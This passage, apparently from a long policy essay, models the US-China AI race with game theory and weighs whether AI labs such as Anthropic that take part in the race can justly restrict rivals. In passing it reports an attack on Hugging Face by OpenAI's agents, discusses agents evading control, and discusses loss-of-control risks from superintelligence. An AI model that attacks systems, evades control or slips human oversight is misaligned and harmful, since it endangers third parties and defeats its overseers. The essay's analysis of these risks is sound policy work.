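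Something similar may have happened in the Cold War. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than America did. It is hard to tell how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one.

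There is little direct evidence that American talk of an AI race has changed Chinese AI policy. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. American actions have probably mattered more than talk, because chip controls would have pushed Beijing towards its own chips even if no American executive had talked of a race.

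### Trading safety for speed

If the race is real, it could make developers careless, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this could happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

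A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success falls from 1 with no "enmity" to 0, the same as a disaster, with full enmity. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with maximum capability set to 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as caution.

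| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding more teams usually does too. Knowing more about the teams' capabilities also tends to add danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team with no information can't tell when doing so would help it. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

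In the model, when all capabilities are known, the best team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk. This supports Amodei's view that a longer lead allows more caution. But only the lead over the nearest competitor counts, and restricting Moonshot does not widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two companies are pushing each other to hurry, weakening Chinese labs will not slow them down much.

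### If the winner takes everything

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first powerful AI would be transformative. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what else would have to be true if it were. They think the argument for racing needs to assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. From these two premises they derive three dangers.

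The first risk is war, because a rival that knows it is about to become defenceless has good reason to attack first. This is the fear behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, since a rival that can't spy on the project has more reason to attack. If it can spy, it can copy the work and keep up.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Superintelligence would probably give a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast in the final stage of development, since otherwise other countries would keep pace. Such fast improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system.

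Finally, a few people would control the superintelligence, which would give them an advantage over their own courts, legislature and voters as well as over foreign armies. They could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and add the simpler risk that America might lose. They also point out that two governments unsure of each other's AI could go to war, each thinking it was the stronger.

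These arguments work best against people who accept the premise about decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, and wants chip controls in order to slow China's military modernisation, can reject that premise and still support them. Katzke and Futerman allow for this by distinguishing racing to superintelligence from seeking a general lead in technology.

A supporter of racing could also accept all three dangers but argue that China will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States and China are in a "trust dilemma", in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. They conclude that inspections could keep both sides from racing even if they were far from perfect.

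How good the inspections must be depends heavily on how bad it is to be cheated. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The payoffs they print for the other two outcomes would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their description. Swapping those two payoffs fixes this, giving 2 to a country that races alone and 0 to its victim. A country should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. But Katzke and Futerman also assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst things that could happen to it. If the victim gets −100 instead of 0, the required chance rises to 93%, so on their own assumptions inspections may have to be very good.

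### How a restriction could make the leader bolder

A simple example with made-up numbers shows how holding a rival back could backfire. Winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, and a mutual pause is worth 0. Loss of control is worth −100 to both countries. If nothing goes wrong, the leader has a 60% chance of winning, so a safe race is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to it.

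If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the leader prefers racing to a mutual pause only when 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 100*p*, which means *p* is below 2/102, or about 2%.

Now suppose that a restriction raises the leader's chance of winning to 90%. A safe race is then worth 8 to the leader, and the limit on *p* rises to 8/108, or about 7%. If the true risk is 5%, the leader wanted a mutual pause before the restriction but now wants to race. The rival prefers the pause even more strongly than before, because its chance of winning is now only 10%, but it has less to bargain with.

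In this example, the restriction changes the leader's mind only if the risk is between about 2% and 7%. Below that range the leader races with or without the restriction, and above it the leader wants a mutual pause either way. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk in their own model, and Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. A leader with these payoffs who believed either figure would still want a mutual pause after the restriction. The restriction is more likely to sway politicians who think the danger is real but small.

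### How it could make a pause affordable

A leader can also slow down alone. Suppose the payoffs are the same, racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a pause for safety work would halve that risk. The rival keeps going during the pause. Without a restriction on the rival, pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 30%. With the restriction, the rival gains ground more slowly, and pausing lowers the leader's chance only from 90% to 80%.

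| | Value of racing | Value of pausing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Without the restriction | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| With the restriction | −2.8 | 0.7 |

Without the restriction, the leader races to keep the rival from catching up, but with it the leader pauses. Pausing alone is worth slightly more to the leader than a mutual pause, which is worth 0. A restriction can therefore make a leader both more careful and less interested in an agreement.

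In a similar example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, it goes ahead. A restriction that cut China's chance to 5% would reverse that decision.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimated how much longer a restriction would let a leader pause. In his model, the follower is six months behind but initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months and spends that time on safety research, the risk falls to 29%.

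Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends the longest pause the leader can take to 13.5 months. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the risk barely changes, falling to 28%, but it falls to 24% if the leader uses the extra time. Halving what the follower learns from the leader, for instance through better security, lowers the risk more, to 25% with the 12-month pause and 18% with the longest possible one. In both cases, most of the benefit comes from the leader taking the longer pause. Gan based the scenario partly on judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

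Gan's main figures also assume that once one country builds superintelligence, the danger from the other ends, for example because the winner intervenes to stop it. Chinese officials would find that assumption alarming. If the follower goes on to build its own superintelligence, the 12-month pause leaves the risk at 94%, compared with 99% for a full-speed race. A lead then achieves little unless the follower becomes safer too. If the follower did as much for its own safety as the leader normally does, the risk after the pause would fall from 94% to 62%.

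This supports a proposal by Rendall and colleagues that leading countries should give away their safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can share such methods and still refuse to sell chips.

A gap in compute can also make a joint pause easier to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. A longer catch-up time gives inspectors more time to notice. But a weaker follower expects less control over AI if the agreement collapses into a race, so it has less to lose by cheating. In Gan's example, giving the follower slightly less than an equal share cuts how long the agreement can last from about 19 months to 11.

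### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues, at KU Leuven, two other universities and the Future of Life Institute, asked under what conditions two states would each choose, out of self-interest, to pause work on superintelligence. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has a stake in the answer.

In their model each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. The outcome depends mainly on the size of the leader's advantage, how much better winning is than losing, how uncertain the result is, and how costly it would be to lose control. They find four kinds of race:

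- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, usually because they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to, and otherwise both race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

They measure the harm of losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The table shows how high that multiple must be before each state pauses, in a winner-takes-all race with fairly little uncertainty. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

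| | Leader at 60% | Leader at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard does | 1.1 | Any cost |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader does | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 10.8 | 16.8 |

If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, a leader with a 60% chance of winning is in a Trust race. If the two states had enough confidence in each other, both would pause and there would be no risk; otherwise both would race and the risk of catastrophe would be 15%. A restriction that raised the leader's chance to 90% would turn this into Subversion. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, but the laggard would race, because racing against a paused leader would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The risk would then be about 5%, lower than in a full race but higher than in the joint pause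 that might otherwise have happened. If losing control were ten times as bad as winning is good, both states would pause with or without the restriction.

Greater uncertainty also makes states more willing to pause. Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty as being about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in their formulas, so more uncertainty mainly means that cutting corners helps less. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

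### Why the models disagree

Improving the leader's odds of winning makes it more willing to join a mutual pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but less willing in the worked example. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that the leader is still as likely to win after a mutual pause as before, so it loses little by pausing. The worked example instead gives both sides a payoff of 0 from a pause, as if the pause ended the contest and the leader's advantage with it.

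People have proposed both kinds of pause. Amodei wants a temporary slowdown that preserves the American lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would impose an equal ceiling, perhaps for decades. Tighter restrictions on China would therefore tend to make the United States more willing to accept a pause like Amodei's and less willing to accept the treaty.

How the laggard reacts is also uncertain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. That suggests a restricted rival might take more risks, although the participants had far less to lose than a government does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found in a mathematical model that a weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.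 A small restriction could therefore make a rival more reckless, while a severe one could make it give up. Chinese developers are still releasing strong models, so they don't look close to giving up.

Restraint also depends on how well each side can see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Both race when the risk of disaster is low, they can hold each other to a safe pace without a government when it is high, and either can happen in between. If the firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that can't monitor each other well may each keep going in the hope that the other will stop first.

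Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose how careful to be only once and can't react to what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can resume racing when they see a rival do so, which is closer to an industry that releases new AI models every few weeks. Restrictions can make it harder for rivals to see what each other is doing. For example, a company that trains on smuggled chips has to hide them, whereas one that rents chips in Malaysia leaves a record with the data centre's operator.

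The best evidence about whether a longer lead would improve safety is how American companies have used their current lead. So far, Anthropic's six-week postponement has used only a small part of it. A longer lead will therefore probably not make American companies pause for longer unless something obliges them to.

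## Does taking part in the race weaken the case for restricting others?

The American government and Anthropic both help drive the AI race, and both cite its dangers as a reason to restrict China. Critics object that they use an emergency they helped create to justify the restrictions, condemn others for what they do themselves, and judge a dispute in which they have a stake. Each objection has a long history in law or philosophy, and each weakens some justifications much more than others.

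### Emergencies of one's own making

Someone who picks a fight usually can't claim self-defence if he kills the person he provoked. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, a person may not use deadly force if he provoked the attack intending to cause death or serious injury. Most states also deny the defence to someone who provoked the attack intending to cause a lesser injury.

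Kimberly Ferzan argues in *Provocateurs* (2013) that a provoker who knowingly and unjustifiably creates a risk of being attacked gives up the right to fight off that attack, though the person he provokes doesn't gain a right to attack him. In an example Ferzan takes from a judge, a white supremacist shouts racial insults at the funeral of a black civil rights leader. The mourners would do wrong to attack him, but he may not shoot them if they do. Similarly, even if China is wrong to race, the United States could have weakened its claim of self-defence by provoking it.

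Under a comparable rule in international law, a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on dams that it had agreed by treaty to build on the Danube, saying they threatened its environment. The International Court of Justice rejected its plea of necessity in 1997, partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation. The United States mostly doesn't need this excuse for export controls, since a country may usually decline to sell, but it might need it for preventive sabotage of a Chinese data centre.

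Philosophers disagree about how much of the right to self-defence a provoker should lose. If he lost the right to resist any harm he foresaw, a man who knew that his insult might get him killed would have to let himself be killed, which seems far too harsh. A milder view is that the more responsible he is for the danger, the less of the right he keeps. *What Should We Say We Say about Contrived 'Self-Defense' Defenses?* argues that even someone who manipulates another person into attacking him should keep the legal right to plead self-defence. On the milder view, the United States could still protect itself from China, but it would have to accept more risk and loss than a country that had done nothing to start the race.

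Whether the comparison fits AI depends on how much of the danger the restrictor created and whether creating it was wrong. People don't lose the right to defend themselves by walking past a bully they know is waiting. An American company that sells a useful product isn't provoking anyone just because Chinese companies copy it. The White House came closer to provocation in 2025, when it announced that its goal was global dominance. But China had its own reasons to pursue AI, and it published its plan to lead the world in AI five years before the American chip controls.

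The charge fits the companies better. Several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before leaving to found a competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outran its safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was presumably part of the reason those competitors were hurrying.

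Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told the UN Security Council in September that companies cite the race while making their systems even more powerful, which adds to the risks. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, blames companies for stalling regulation for years. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

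A company can answer that it created only a small part of the race and can't end it alone. The same is true of every company in the race, which gives each some excuse for continuing but none for opposing a limit that binds them all. Anthropic now supports such a limit, which puts it in a better position than a company that cites competition as its excuse while lobbying against regulation.

The comparison with provoked self-defence also fails when somebody else is in danger. In *Othello*, Iago lies to Othello until Othello kills his wife, Desdemona. Ferzan points out that if Iago could stop Othello, he would still have the right to, and having started the trouble would also give him a duty to, even if he had to harm himself. Most of the people an AI disaster would kill, including nearly all the Americans, have no part in the race. Someone who helped create the danger has a stronger duty than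 a bystander to reduce it, and his guilt is no reason to leave the victims unprotected.

This reply is much more useful to a restrictor that fears loss of control than to one that wants to stay ahead. The reply also implies that Iago should risk harm to himself before he harms anyone else. A racing company can reduce the danger most directly by slowing down, so to justify restricting a rival instead, it has to explain why slowing down would not be enough.

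### The right to condemn

Condemning people is different from stopping them, and seems to require a standing that wrongdoers can lose. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed an Israeli ambassador's condemnation of Palestinian terrorism. He asked whether Israel was in a position to condemn terrorism, though he did not defend it. He described two ways to reject a critic's condemnation without denying the charge. The accused can reply that the critic has done the same or worse, or that the critic shares responsibility for the act, for instance by leaving the accused no other effective way to pursue a grievance.

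The first reply applies to American officials when they condemn China's military use of AI. The second applies partly to Anthropic, because it lobbied for the chip shortage that makes distillation more attractive to Chinese developers. But the shortage didn't force MiniMax to use false accounts. MiniMax could have released a weaker model instead, so Anthropic's share of the responsibility is small.

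R. Jay Wallace, another philosopher, argued in 2010 that hypocritical blame is wrong because the hypocrite treats himself as more important than the people he blames. Everyone has an interest in not being blamed, but the hypocrite protects his own interest while disregarding that of people who did the same thing. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends this kind of explanation against recent challenges. On a competing view, the hypocrite is at fault because he isn't really committed to the value he invokes.

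Both explanations count less against critics who include themselves in the criticism. Amodei called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", which includes his own (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Bengio told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that he should have seen some of the most serious risks of his work earlier. He has since turned to research on making AI safe, and few people would say he has no right to warn others. Musk's position was weaker when he called for a pause while setting up a new AI company.

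Restricting someone isn't the same as blaming them, so standing matters less to whether a restriction is right. If an American official and a Swiss one each produced the same proof that a shipment of chips was going to a weapons laboratory, the proof would be an equally good reason to stop it. Requiring critics to be blameless can also go too far. A reply to Cohen, also called *Casting the first stone*, argues that anger motivated his criticism of Israel and that he had no standing to make it. If only blameless people could object to dangerous AI, many of those who understand it best would have to keep quiet.

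But those who want to restrict a rival often need its cooperation. A government with enough power can stop a shipment without the rival's consent, whereas Amodei's plan to pace the frontier depends on Beijing accepting limits voluntarily. If whoever requests such limits is still racing, the rival can reasonably ask for the same restraint in return.

### Judging one's own case

In 1689 John Locke argued that people should not judge their own cases because self-love makes them partial to themselves and their friends. He thought this was a good reason to have governments, and noted that the rulers of independent countries have no common judge above them. An AI company can submit to its own government, but the United States and China have no comparable authority to decide between them.

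A party that restricts its rivals while competing with them can be sincere and still be a poor judge of whether it should win. The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 2009, when it ruled that a West Virginia judge should not have heard a coal company's appeal because the company's chief executive had spent $3 million to help elect him. The Court found that the risk of bias was too serious, without finding that the judge was actually biased.

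Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives an example of how much can depend on such judgements. He supposes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if both go slowly. Rushing to get there first then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the competitor is going to rush anyway, but raises it by 40 points if the competitor would go slowly.

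The argument for rushing in this example therefore rests mainly on the beliefs that the competitor is more dangerous and that it won't hold back. A country in a race is a poor judge of both. Its competitor can make the same argument with the percentages swapped, and at least one of them must be wrong about which is more dangerous. If both would run a 60% risk, the world is no safer if one wins rather than the other.

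People inside the industry describe this kind of bias. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He also rejected each American company's claim that it has to be first because only it would use AI morally, a claim that can be true of at most one company.

An interested party can still be right, and often knows more than anyone else. Anthropic, for example, knows better than its critics what its models can do. Nvidia and the Chinese government also have a stake, so ignoring every interested party would leave few informed sources. It makes more sense to ask interested parties for evidence that others can check, and to let someone else decide where that evidence leaves room for judgement.

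### The race to the top

Anthropic defends taking part mainly by arguing that it makes the race safer, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When a company publishes its safety methods, competitors can adopt them, and when it becomes known for responsible practices, competitors have to match them to attract the same researchers and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

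He admits a tension in this strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise others' standards but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the strategy works to some extent for companies that aren't leading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if a company can spread its safety practices from second place, Anthropic needs some other reason to be first. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate.

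There is some evidence that competitors do copy Anthropic. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Other leading companies then published their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators.

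But Anthropic has since weakened its policy, and competitors can copy that too. It had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model at the third level without all the detail it had promised about the fourth, and said that a 2024 revision had made the old policy outdated. Nine months later it dropped the pledge to pause.

The race to the top has probably spread easy practices, such as publishing a policy, more effectively than restraint that means giving up a lead. Competitors seem to have used Anthropic's delay of Mythos to catch up. OpenAI did at first limit the release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request.

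The defence is weakest for the developers that Anthropic most wants to restrict. American companies compete with Anthropic for staff and customers, so they feel pressure to match its practices. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and probably few researchers are choosing between it and Moonshot. Chinese developers could still adopt its published safety methods, but tighter chip controls don't encourage them to.

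### The critics and a resignation

Karpf thinks Amodei's fears are sincere but come second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The listing is weaker evidence of this than it seems, since a company that believes it must stay at the frontier needs a great deal of money. Amodei's strategy could therefore explain the listing as well as greed could. Going public does add shareholders who expect growth, which may make restraint harder later. Karpf also accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, but in November Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and called for a law.

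Jacob Coxon spent three years researching pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his statement, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take.

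Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had little to gain from exaggerating the company's importance. But according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He expected the pressure to win would eventually make companies cut corners, and thought people used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. His account is therefore better evidence of the company's incentives than of misconduct.

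His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, but considered the risk from present models low. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

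Within days of Coxon's resignation, the leaders of rival laboratories agreed that they should slow down. Earlier events, especially the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had made agreement more likely, and people listened to Coxon because he had worked at the frontier. Still, he probably did more for a slowdown by leaving than he could have by staying. That counts against the view that people who care about safety need to be at the front of the race to have influence.

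Bengio's letter asked others who prioritise safety to follow him. He granted that employees have good reason to stay at the companies, where they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. As an alternative, he offered LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

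If the most cautious researchers leave, the companies may carry on with less cautious ones. This worry is serious when the person leaving can delay a release or report a danger, but it is much weaker for someone in Coxon's job, whose work mainly made models more capable.

### How to tell whether Anthropic lowers the total risk

Amodei claims that the world is safer than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but an invented figure can illustrate the comparison. Suppose that each extra year of safety work before dangerous AI arrives removes a fifth of the remaining risk. If Anthropic's competition brings that AI forward by a year, the company has to remove a fifth of the risk in other ways to offset the lost work. If the AI arrives two years earlier, the company has to remove 36%.

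To estimate how much Anthropic speeds up the field, researchers could check whether competitors hurry their releases after each new Claude model and how much Chinese developers learn from Claude. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following American work suggests that leading companies speed up those behind them.

Researchers could estimate how much safer Anthropic makes the field by looking for practices that competitors adopted after Anthropic did, would not have adopted otherwise, and kept when they became expensive. A competitor delaying a profitable model because Anthropic had delayed its own would be especially good evidence. Evaluators with access to several companies could also compare how often each company's agents evade control, and check whether the rate falls after a company adopts one of Anthropic's methods.

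Anthropic could make its claim easier to test by saying in advance what would change its mind. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would discover this. Anthropic could answer him by publishing a list of findings that would make it stop training and having outsiders check for them. The pledge it dropped in February was a step in that direction.

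Even if Anthropic lowers the total risk by taking part in the race, that justifies only its participation. To justify restricting a particular rival, Anthropic needs separate evidence that the restriction would lower the risk further.

### What would strengthen a participant's case

A participant has a better case for restricting others if it also restrains itself in a way that sets it back. Similarly, under a traditional rule of criminal law, someone who starts a fight can regain the right of self-defence by withdrawing and making that clear to his opponent. Such restraint also removes some of the danger the participant created, and it is harder to fake than a statement of concern. Anthropic's six-week training delay may not have set it back enough to count for much. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also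 had to buy the shares that day.

Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, according to Quartz (2026). Carlsmith adds that if one company drops out, the remaining ones pose the same danger. This is a serious objection to pausing alone for a company whose nearest competitor is at most a few months behind. It is weaker for the American government, which could slow all its companies together and has a longer lead over China to use up.

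Whoever restricts others should also be willing to live under the same rule. Noam Chomsky's *Who are the global terrorists?* calls it a moral truism that a principle we apply to antagonists must apply to us too. A ban on training very capable models without outside tests meets this standard if it covers every developer, but not if it covers only Chinese ones. The five official nuclear powers fell short of the standard when they accepted only a vague duty to negotiate disarmament.

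Supporters of American controls can argue that equal rules are unfair when the parties differ, since few people think police and burglars should have the same right to carry weapons. But a country that restricts others can write the difference into a rule that applies to everyone, for instance by allowing the most powerful AI only where independent courts can stop its misuse. The United States would then have to let someone check whether it qualified. Its June order against Anthropic would count against it, because it published neither evidence nor criteria for the order.

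Outside verification is the natural remedy for partiality. Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal for a company to go ahead with a system that could endanger humanity until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He wants companies to justify their safety in at least as much detail as the nuclear and airline industries do. At present, Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. Karpf quotes a critic who says Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the group Amodei suggested as an evaluator.

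A government agency with legal powers could verify compliance among companies in one country. A neutral inspector for the United States and China would be much harder to find. An American inspector would probably want America to stay ahead, and a Chinese inspector might pass on what they learned about American methods. Teams from both countries could check each other's bias, but each government would still have to show its most valuable work to its main rival's experts. Verification between rivals will therefore probably have to start with less sensitive facts, such as where the chips are.

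A restrictor may owe compensation even if the restriction is justified. Ferzan discusses someone who recklessly starts a fire and then has to destroy property to make a firebreak. He should make the firebreak, but he bears some responsibility for the loss. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept its ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court agreed that staying was reasonable but made the shipowner pay for the damage. A Malaysian data centre operator that has broken no rule is in much the same position as the dock's owner. A Chinese hospital that can't get enough computing power has a similar complaint.

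Compensating people in a rival country could help fund the danger that the restrictions are meant to reduce. If the United States gave a Chinese hospital chips or money, Beijing could move its own resources from hospitals to weapons. This is a good reason to offer help that is hard to divert, such as medical discoveries or access to a medical model that runs on American computers. The objection has little force against paying the Malaysian company.

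An emergency justifies a restriction only while the emergency lasts, so a participant's case is also stronger if the restriction has an end date. Without one, officials can turn a measure against a particular danger into a permanent effort to keep a rival weak. If officials must publish their reasons to renew the restriction before it expires, they have to show that the danger remains and explain how they have used the time so far.

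Expiry dates can become a formality. Congress set them for some of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it kept renewing those powers, and the last of them didn't lapse until 2020. A rival could also prepare for the date and start a dangerous project the day after. Ending the restrictions when a condition is met, rather than on a set date, would avoid that problem. The United States could, for instance, promise to lift its chip controls once Chinese data centres had admitted inspectors and Chinese models had passed the same safety tests as American ones. Beijing could then shorten the restrictions by making its AI safer, which it can't do under today's controls.
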